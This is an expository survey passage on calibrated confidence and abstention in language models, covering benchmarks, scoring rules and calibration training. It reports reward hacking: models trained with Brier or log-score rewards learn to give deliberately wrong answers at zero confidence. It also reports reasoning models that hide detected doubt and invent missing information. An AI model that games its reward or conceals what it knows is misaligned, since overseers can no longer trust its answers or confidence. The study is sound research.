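A well-calibrated statement helps only if readers understand it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults who use AI a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it appeared with no indicator, with source icons, or with an expression of high or low confidence (such as a label, "85%" or "30%", or a cautious sentence). The researchers assigned the confidence levels, so the experiment measured how people interpret stated confidence, not how well a chatbot reports it.

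On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, people rated answers marked with high confidence 3.77 and those marked with low confidence 3.62. Ratings for correct and incorrect answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. Low stated confidence therefore lowered ratings about as much as an actual error did. Neither lowered them much, and many people would still have trusted an answer that confidently recommended an overdose.

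The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. Trust rose by 0.45 points after correct answers and fell by 1.42 after wrong ones. Averaged over correct and wrong answers, it fell by 0.57 among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors are particularly damaging to trust. Part of the difference may arise because high confidence had raised people's expectations, leaving more room for a drop. Each person also saw only one answer, whereas regular users could learn over time how far to rely on a chatbot's confidence numbers.

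A more basic problem is that the eight users interviewed disagreed about what stated confidence meant. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer matched its source, and one thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked. Several switched between meanings during their interview. Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, but participants in the large experiment initially trusted percentages less than any other indicator.

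Phrases are just as ambiguous. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages, up to ten per language, what range of probabilities a hedged answer conveyed. The average range was 22 to 29 points wide, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher probabilities to phrases meant to express low certainty, and Japanese speakers gave lower ones to phrases meant to express high certainty. An AI model wrote the phrases separately in each language, so some of this variation may come from the phrases themselves. Either way, a chatbot whose hedges are calibrated for English readers could mislead people reading its answers in another language.

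## Did selective prediction shape how abstention is measured?

Confidence is useful mainly when someone acts on it, for example by withholding an answer that is probably wrong. Selective prediction research had produced a theory of when to do this decades before language models existed, and several recent benchmarks use its formula to score abstention. A classifier's developer decides when it abstains by setting a threshold on its confidence, but a language model usually has to write "I don't know" without anyone setting a threshold.

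### Chow's rule

In a 1957 paper on machines that read printed characters, C. K. Chow gave them a reject option, which let them decline to name a character that was too unclear. To see when declining pays, suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns on average

$$p - (1-p)L,$$

which is better than abstaining only if

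$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. With a penalty of 3, an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so even a wild guess can raise the average score.

The rule assumes calibrated probabilities. If a model is right on only 70% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence, it will still give them all at $L = 3$ and lose 0.2 points per answer on average. A developer with labelled examples can avoid this by choosing the threshold that scores best on them, which only requires the confidence to rank answers well.

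### Guaranteed error rates

Sometimes no one can quantify how harmful an error is. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that can hand control back to the driver. It is hard to say how many unnecessary handovers are as bad as one mistake, so the paper's method lets the user choose an acceptable error rate instead of a penalty.

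Papers on selective prediction describe a classifier by its risk (the share of its answers that are wrong) and its coverage (the share of inputs it answers). A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage, so it is the accuracy-coverage curve turned upside down. Chow studied the same trade-off in a 1970 paper on errors and rejections.

Their method takes a trained classifier and finds a threshold using labelled images that the classifier has not seen. For each threshold it tries, it counts the $m$ images above the threshold and the $k$ errors among them. It then solves for the error rate $b$ at which so few errors would be very unlikely:

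$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{m-j} = \delta.$$

The true error rate is below $b$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The method lowers the threshold to accept more images if $b$ is below the user's target, and raises it otherwise. If there are no errors on the $m$ accepted images, the equation becomes $(1-b)^m = \delta$. For $\delta = 0.001$, having no errors on 100 images guarantees only an error rate below 6.7%, while having none on 1,000 guarantees a rate below 0.7%. Because the search tries several thresholds, it divides $\delta$ among them.

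Geifman and El-Yaniv let a ResNet abstain on some ImageNet photographs to guarantee, with 99.9% probability, an error rate of at most 2%. When allowed five guesses per photograph, the network classified 59% of the test photographs, with an actual error rate of 1.9%. With one guess, it classified 26% under the same guarantee and 65% when the error limit was raised to 10%.

The confidence score in these experiments was just the largest softmax probability. Monte Carlo dropout did no better on small images and much worse on ImageNet, where its error rate at 60% coverage was more than 20%, compared with 10% for the softmax.

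### From photographs to questions

The guarantee holds only if new images come from the same source as those used to set the threshold. Users of a question-answering system ask about whatever they like, so in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested what happens when this condition fails. They trained a BERT model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from another dataset, such as one about news articles.

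The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions but not on the familiar ones, so wrong answers to unfamiliar questions ranked above right answers to familiar ones. When the model's own probabilities were used to choose which questions to answer, it could answer 48% of them at 80% accuracy. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have raised this to 75%.

Kamath and colleagues then trained a separate classifier to predict whether the model was right, using the lengths of the passage and the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. The classifier's training data included questions from a third dataset, which provided examples of the model's errors on unfamiliar material. Coverage at 80% accuracy rose to 56%. Averaging the model's probabilities over 30 runs with dropout did slightly better, at 57%, but needed 30 times the computation.

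This work kept both the metric and the method, still using a threshold on numerical confidence to decide which answers to show users. Kamath and colleagues also distinguished between questions that nobody could answer from the information given and questions that a particular model would get wrong. Selective prediction concerns the second kind. Later benchmarks for language models have covered both, but they define and score abstention differently.

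### Benchmarks that let a model decline

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. Its writers kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models had got it wrong. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" and advice to search the web count as not attempted.

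Wei and colleagues combined these grades into an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones. If $c$ is the share answered correctly and $a$ the share attempted, it equals

$$F = \frac{2c}{1+a}.$$

Attempting one more question raises this score if the chance of being right is more than $F/2$. GPT-4o, with an F-score of 38%, would gain from any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the F-score can reward guessing and suggested subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer, which is Chow's scoring. The table applies three penalties to their results, with scores in points per 100 questions.

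| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 38.2 | −22.6 | −144.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 28.9 | −7.2 | −79.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 5.1 | −14.5 | −53.7 |

A different model ranks first under each penalty. With a penalty of 3, the model that can answer the fewest questions correctly comes first because it declines most often, and a model that never answered would have scored higher than all three.

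Researchers can plot a full risk-coverage curve for a classifier that outputs a numerical confidence, because they can try every threshold after the test. They get only one point on the curve for a language model that declines questions without a threshold they can adjust. The table therefore can't show how GPT-4o would have performed if it had declined more often.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, adopted a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Its benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The prompt tells the model to say when it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer, but it doesn't mention the penalty. The score, called the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining to answer earns zero, as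 does an answer that is accurate but at the wrong level of detail.

At first, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 points. GPT-5 was more accurate, at 39% against 36%, but it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not answer correctly. Jackson and colleagues call this share the hallucination rate.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. On the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, with 68% of answers right. Its score implies that about 22% were wrong, a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon is outside the top three for accuracy, where third place is 66%, so it can have given at most about 12% wrong answers. It leads because it makes fewer errors, despite answering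 fewer questions correctly.

A model can score higher on an index of this kind without getting better at abstaining. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro took first place in 2025 with 13 points, although its hallucination rate remained high. It ranked first mainly because it was 14 points more accurate than the previous best.

The hallucination rate has the opposite weakness, because a model can lower it by refusing to answer. On an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined almost everything. Refusing helps less on the index. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the original 36 models but would now put it far behind the leaders.

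### Questions that nobody could answer

The other kind of abstention concerns flawed questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg/kg. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the user hasn't stated, so the model should not name a dose, however much it knows about veterinary medicine.

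Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. These questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or recent events, or leave out necessary information. For one dataset, the researchers took school mathematics problems and deleted everything before the final question.

A reply counts as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, adds a caveat, asks for clarification or points out what is wrong with the question. A small language model classifies the replies, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. A model that always abstained would have perfect recall, so Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high, which suggests that the models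 tested weren't refusing indiscriminately.

Larger Llama models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models trained to reason abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. They often made up the missing information, and some gave a definite answer after their reasoning expressed doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally detect when a problem has no solution but don't report it in their answers. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not describe current models.

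AbstentionBench draws little on Chow's work. Each question has a fixed label for whether the model should abstain, so the correct choice does not depend on how likely the model is to answer correctly. The benchmark scores abstention as a classification task in its own right, using recall and precision, with no penalty or threshold.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most benchmarks don't reward abstaining. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps explain why models still make things up after post-training. If a right answer earns 1 point, everything else earns 0, including "I don't know". Some answer must have a chance of being right, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining however unsure the model is, which is Chow's rule with $L = 0$.

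They illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

To find out how common such scoring is, they examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). Nine of the ten gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, grades replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so guessing may score higher than abstaining there too.

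Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error doesn't measure fabrication, since a calibrated model can still be wrong every time.

The survey covers ten prominent benchmarks that the researchers picked rather than sampled at random, and declining to answer would make little sense on some of them. IFEval, for instance, tests whether a model can follow instructions such as writing a summary without commas. Still, the ten include many of the benchmarks whose scores developers advertise. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues argue that adding separate tests of uncertainty won't be enough while the main scoreboards "keep rewarding lucky guesses".

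The argument about expected scores is a proof, but the claim that these scores cause fabrication is an inference about how companies behave. The inference is plausible because developers use benchmark results to choose data, methods and models. But companies can resist the pressure to maximize these scores, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy.

### Chow's rule written into the prompt

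Penalties for errors are an old idea, and Kalai and colleagues cite Chow's 1970 paper for it. Their proposal is to tell the model what the penalty is, which they call an open rubric. They state it as a reward for abstaining: a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns $t$. Answering then pays if $p > t$. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ gives

$$\text{right: } 1, \qquad \text{abstain: } 0, \qquad \text{wrong: } -\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

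This is Chow's scoring with $L = t/(1-t)$, and solving for $t$ gives his threshold, $L/(1+L)$. A prompt that offers 75% credit for abstaining is therefore equivalent to one that sets a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer.

They tested open rubrics on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. When the announced penalty was zero, so abstaining was pointless, the model instead chose the better of its two answers. Each cell of the table gives the average score without this check, then the average score with it.

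| Model | Unannounced, penalty 0 | Unannounced, penalty 1 | Announced, penalty 0 | Announced, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.43 / 0.52 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.05 / 0.28 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.02 / 0.21 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

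The check lowered ordinary accuracy, the first column of results, for every model, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject a method that reduces false answers. With an announced penalty, the check raised every score. Its small gains at an announced penalty of 0 are not evidence about abstention, because there the check was choosing between answers. The check also requires three calls to the model, and the researchers did not adjust for the extra calls.

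Stating the penalty in the prompt helped even without the check. With a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 gained nine points of accuracy when told that only right answers counted, which suggests that it had been withholding many correct answers. The same instruction also moved GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini in accuracy, 21.8% to 20.2%.

The models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, the prompt made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%, but a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right. A model with calibrated confidence that followed Chow's rule would have a positive expected score, or zero if its confidence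 never reached the threshold.

A model could get these negative scores because it overestimates its chance of being right, or because it estimates that chance correctly but fails to act on it. In Chow's setting only the first can happen, because the designer applies the threshold. A single score from an open rubric doesn't show which fault caused it.

### Averaging over every penalty

The Behavioral Alignment Score isolates the first fault. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, ask the model for an answer and a confidence $s$, then apply Chow's rule on its behalf at every threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. At thresholds up to $s$, the answer counts and earns 1 if right or $-t/(1-t)$ if wrong. At higher thresholds the rule abstains and earns 0. Averaging over all thresholds gives

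$$U = \begin{cases} \displaystyle\int_0^s 1\,dt = s & \text{if the answer is right,}\\[2ex] \displaystyle\int_0^s \frac{-t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.90, and a wrong one loses 1.40. At 99% confidence the wrong answer loses 3.62.

If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected score is $s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$. Its slope is $1 - (1-p)/(1-s)$, which is zero at $s = p$, so the expected score is highest when the stated confidence $s$ equals $p$. The new metric is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but it can be interpreted in terms of decisions. The log score gives a very large penalty to a right answer stated with almost no confidence, whereas the new metric gives it a score close to zero, about the same as an abstention.

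For the 200 answers in the earlier worked example, half at 90% confidence and half at 60%, the score is 0.221. Correcting the 90% confidences to 70% raises it to 0.286, and assigning 65% to every answer gives 0.283. The new score ranks these three sets of confidences in the same order as the Brier and log scores do.

Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. On multiple-choice medical questions, the larger models had positive scores. On SimpleQA, every model had a negative score, which means a user who relied on the stated confidence would have done better to ignore every answer. ECEs on SimpleQA ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. GPT-4o got 11.7% of AIME mathematics problems right and scored −5.06, about what a model with that accuracy would score by always claiming 99.9% confidence.

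The penalty for a wrong answer at 100% confidence is infinite, so researchers must record such claims as slightly less than certain. The loss is 3.62 if 100% is recorded as 99%, and 5.91 if it is recorded as 99.9%. When a model often claims certainty, its score therefore depends partly on which value researchers choose.

### Targeted abstention and refusal

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence and to decide for themselves whether to answer. The prompt included a scoring rule and five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main experiment, a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 and "I don't know" scored 0.4. If $p$ is the probability of being right, answering has the higher expected score when $p - (1-p) > 0.4$, so the threshold is 70%. The scoring rule appeared only in the prompt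 and was not used to train the model.

The researchers also wanted to distinguish useful caution, which withholds wrong answers, from mere refusal. Whenever a model abstained, they made it give its best guess in a second step. They then calculated a score by adding the share of wrong answers withheld to the share of right answers kept and subtracting 1. A model that always refuses or always answers scores 0, and one that withholds all its wrong answers and keeps all its right ones scores 1.

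The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions, many of them about obscure people and things. The last column is calculated by applying the announced payoffs to the published figures.

| Method | Coverage | Wrong, among answers given | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers kept | Targeting | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% | 0.04 | −0.05 |
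| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% | 0.44 | 0.34 |

An ordinary threshold on stated confidence targeted this model's errors better than I-CALM did when both answered the same number of questions. I-CALM did better on the other two models tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, and across all three its targeting score was 28.7% higher than that of the best baseline with matched coverage. Simply permitting models to say "I don't know" was unreliable, since it made Llama decline 99.8% of the questions.

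In further tests, the announced payoff for abstaining had the largest effect. Asking the models for their confidence kept them from abstaining indiscriminately, and the principles shifted abstention somewhat towards questions they would have answered wrongly.

The points column supports Kalai and colleagues' finding. Under I-CALM, GPT-5 mini was right on 64% of the answers it gave, below the 70% threshold, and it would have earned 0.40 per question by always abstaining. The method that Zong and colleagues criticize as too cautious withheld more than half of the right answers but earned the most points under their own payoffs. Targeting and total points can therefore favour different methods, and a study that reports only one can mislead readers.

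### Penalties, hedges and questions

No single penalty for wrong answers suits everyone. Kalai and colleagues note that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than overstating the number of people an elevator can carry. An open rubric specifies the penalty for a test, but they acknowledge that users rarely put a confidence threshold in their questions. The Behavioral Alignment Score averages over a range of penalties instead of using one, so the result depends on how they are weighted. Its uniform average gives thresholds above 90% a tenth of the weight, which may be too little for a hospital. Wu and colleagues allow other weightings for such uses.

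Benchmarks can make the choice of penalty less important by publishing the shares of right, wrong and declined answers, as SimpleQA does, so that users can apply their own penalty. This is only a partial solution, because a model told about the penalty would have declined a different set of questions. Testing at several announced penalties comes closer to the full curve that selective prediction provides for a classifier.

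Language models can also hedge or offer several guesses, and benchmarks grade these replies differently. SimpleQA counts a reply as wrong if it adds an incorrect name to the correct one, even if it also says "I am not totally sure". AA-Omniscience's grading instructions treat a reply as not attempted if the model says it doesn't know and then suggests two possible names. In AbstentionBench, a caveat can be enough for a reply to count as abstaining. The same model could therefore seem more cautious on one benchmark than on another, even if it writes the same way on both.

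Asking a question can be better than answering or abstaining, the two options Chow considered. Suppose a correct dose for the dog earns 1 point, a wrong dose loses 3, and the model has a 70% chance of being right if it guesses her weight. Answering loses 0.2 points on average, and abstaining earns 0. If learning the weight would raise the chance to 95%, the eventual answer would be worth $0.95 - 0.05 \times 3 = 0.80$ points on average. Asking is then the best choice unless the user loses more than 0.80 points from the delay. A benchmark that ends after one reply can count such a question as abstention, as AbstentionBench does, but it can't measure how much better the next answer would have been.

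## Can a model be trained to report doubt and to abstain?

Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer makes it abstain more often, but not often enough. Developers can instead train the model, either on examples that express doubt where it is warranted or by rewarding accurate confidence. On questions like those in the training set, the best methods remove most of the miscalibration with little loss of accuracy. They help less on other kinds of question, and most of them need answers that someone can check.

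### Learning to refuse from past mistakes

The simplest method builds training data from the model's own errors. A developer asks the model questions with known answers and notes which ones it gets wrong. One version of *R-Tuning* (2023) then trains the model to refuse those questions, with replies such as "I do not know the answer." The main version keeps the correct answer in the training text and adds a statement of how sure the model is, so that training still uses every correct answer.

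The researchers tested models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. After the first kind of training, the models refused a very high share of unanswerable questions, although a model that refused every question would score even higher on that test. Pretrained models and models with ordinary fine-tuning rarely refused any. Larger models were generally better at refusing.

Other methods of this kind differ mainly in how they identify what the model doesn't know. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, list several signals researchers have used, including agreement among samples, token probabilities and the unfamiliarity of the topic. They object that a model trained this way cannot be better calibrated than the labels it learns from.

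Refusal labels also discard information. A question the model gets right 45% of the time may receive the same label as one it never gets right, and the training data fix a single threshold for everyone. Training the model to write "sure" or "unsure" preserves more of this information. If the model is right on 60% of a group of similar questions, 60% of the training examples for that group are labeled "sure", and the log score is best when the model gives that word a probability of 60%. A developer could use this probability as a confidence score and choose a threshold later.

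### Restoring calibration with more fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues tried to repair the probabilities that models assign to option letters. They fine-tuned four models that had already been through preference training, using 3,000 multiple-choice questions from three datasets (MMLU, a medical exam set and a science set). The loss was the log score on the correct letter. The table compares ECEs on new questions from the same three datasets and on ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data.

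| Model | Same sets: before | Temperature | Fine-tuning | ARC: before | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Accuracy on the first three sets rose by one to four points, and the models did about as well as before in comparisons of their chat replies. Fine-tuning beat temperature scaling on familiar questions for all four models, but clearly for only two on ARC. But when the researchers measured calibration over all four options instead of only the chosen one, temperature scaling had the lower error on the familiar questions for every model.

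Xiao and colleagues credit the improvement to knowledge of the subject, but a return to training with a proper scoring rule may explain it better. More knowledge did not bring better calibration when they also trained the Llama model on the text of the questions. Its accuracy on the first three sets reached 83%, but its ECE was 0.090, even with an extra penalty for miscalibration. When they used the calibration penalty alone, the model drifted towards random guessing, with 25% accuracy and almost no calibration error.

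### Why a scoring rule alone rewards wrong answers

Reinforcement learning can train the confidence a model writes in its reply without anyone working out the right confidence in advance. The model answers, states a confidence $q$ and receives a reward based on $q and whether the answer was right. A proper scoring rule, which seems an obvious choice of reward, guarantees that honest forecasts score best on average only if the forecaster can't influence the outcome. That condition holds for a weather service forecasting rain, but not for a language model, which chooses the answer it is assessing.

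Suppose the reward is the negative Brier score, $-(q-z)^2$, where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the best report is $q = p$, which earns on average

$$-p(1-p)^2 - (1-p)p^2 = -p(1-p).$$

A model whose best answer has a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of −0.24 if it gives that answer and states 60% confidence. If it gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states 0% confidence, it receives 0. The model therefore gets a higher reward for a deliberate mistake unless it is certain of being right.

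Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fix this by adding a point for correctness. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

$$R = z - (q-z)^2.$$

The extra point doesn't depend on $q$, so the best report is still $q = p$. The average reward becomes

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2.$$

The honest answer now earns 0.36, while the deliberate mistake still earns 0. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

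Adding a point to the log score doesn't work. With an honest report, the average reward is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.6$ this is −0.07, so a deliberate mistake with 0% confidence still earns a higher reward, as it does for every $p$ between 0 and about 0.65. A larger bonus $\lambda$ shrinks this range but can't remove it, because the log score's unlimited penalties can outweigh any fixed bonus. The slope of the average reward, $\lambda + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, is negative whenever $p$ is below $1/(1+e^{\lambda})$.

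Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw, but it could also answer "−1", which was always wrong. When the reward was the log score plus a point for a correct answer, the model learned to answer "−1" with zero confidence almost every time, so it was perfectly calibrated and never right. When the Brier score replaced the log score, it made real predictions and was right 34% of the time. In a separate test on real questions, training with the Brier score alone reduced a model's accuracy to zero.

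### What RLCR achieved

In the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence. They trained one version on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from many of the examples. They trained another on mathematics problems with numerical answers. The comparison models received rewards only for correct answers. As another comparison, they trained a second 7B model to predict whether the first one's answers were right.

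| Training set and method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
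| Same, with a second model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on the training task by less than a point. It greatly reduced ECE there and roughly halved it on other tasks, but ECE on those tasks was still above 0.2, which is poor. On mathematics, the second model was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it requires running two large models.

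The reward mattered more for calibration than the written analysis did. The HotpotQA model's ECE rose only from 0.03 to 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip the analysis. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write one lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR also worked on OLMo 2 7B, but less well on Qwen3 8B, where ECE fell from 0.36 to 0.23.

In one attempt to improve the method, a side effect of training looked like a loss of knowledge. To get better analyses on mathematics, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. ECE on other tasks fell to 0.18, but accuracy dropped to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a short warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

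### Training only the confidence

A model can't learn to make deliberate mistakes if training can't change its answers. Bani-Harouni and colleagues had the model answer first and then state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. They held the answer fixed and applied the reward only to the confidence. Because this fixes $p$, the probability that the answer is correct, they could safely use the log score, though they capped its largest penalties.

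Training Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA reduced its ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A probe trained on the model's activations had a similar ECE of 0.019 but a lower AUROC of 0.817. Agreement among samples was less well calibrated than either method, and it requires several answers to each question.

Training improved calibration on one new task but not the other. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, ECE rose slightly, from 0.282 to 0.293, though AUROC also rose, from 0.543 to 0.639. The probe transferred worse than the trained model on both sets, which is some reason to prefer training the model's own confidence.

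Damani and colleagues tested a similar approach by applying a Brier reward only to the analysis and confidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may each improve the other. It may also be hard to retrain a model's confidence once the model is uniformly overconfident.

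### Rewards that cannot be gamed

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out in general which rewards encourage both honesty and effort. Let a right answer at confidence $c$ earn $f(c)$ and a wrong one earn $g(c)$. The average reward is $p f(c) + (1-p)g(c)$. For honest reporting to be best, its slope must be zero at $c = p$:

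$$p f'(p) + (1-p) g'(p) = 0.$$

An honestly reported answer then has the value $W(p) = p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$. The condition above cancels most of the terms in its slope, leaving

$$W'(p) = f(p) - g(p).$$

Better answers earn more as long as a right answer never earns less than a wrong one at the same confidence. The reward for a right answer, $f$, rises with confidence and the reward for a wrong one, $g$, falls, so this condition only needs checking near zero confidence. The Brier score alone doesn't meet it, because at 0% confidence a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. Adding one point for a right answer makes both rewards 0, which meets the condition. Under the log score, a right answer at 0% confidence earns minus infinity, so no finite bonus is large enough.

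Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen 2.5 3B with both kinds of reward. The table shows accuracy by difficulty on a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs missing.

| Reward | Can be gamed? | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log score | Yes | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness + double Brier score | Yes | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
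| Correctness + Brier score (RLCR) | No | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

The losses in accuracy closely match the theory. With a doubled Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer scores better than the best answer whenever the best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right, and accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions. With the log score, the threshold is 65%, and accuracy fell further. Some of the models began answering "Unknown" with zero confidence during training.

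A developer might miss this problem on an easier dataset. When Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA with the log score plus a point, accuracy fell only from 62.1% to 59.5%, and they saw no deliberate mistakes. Tan and colleagues also found a drop of only about one percentage point on the ordinary version of HotpotQA. In theory, the log score is safe if developers give it less weight and keep confidence slightly away from 0% and 100%. The scaled-down version lost almost no accuracy.

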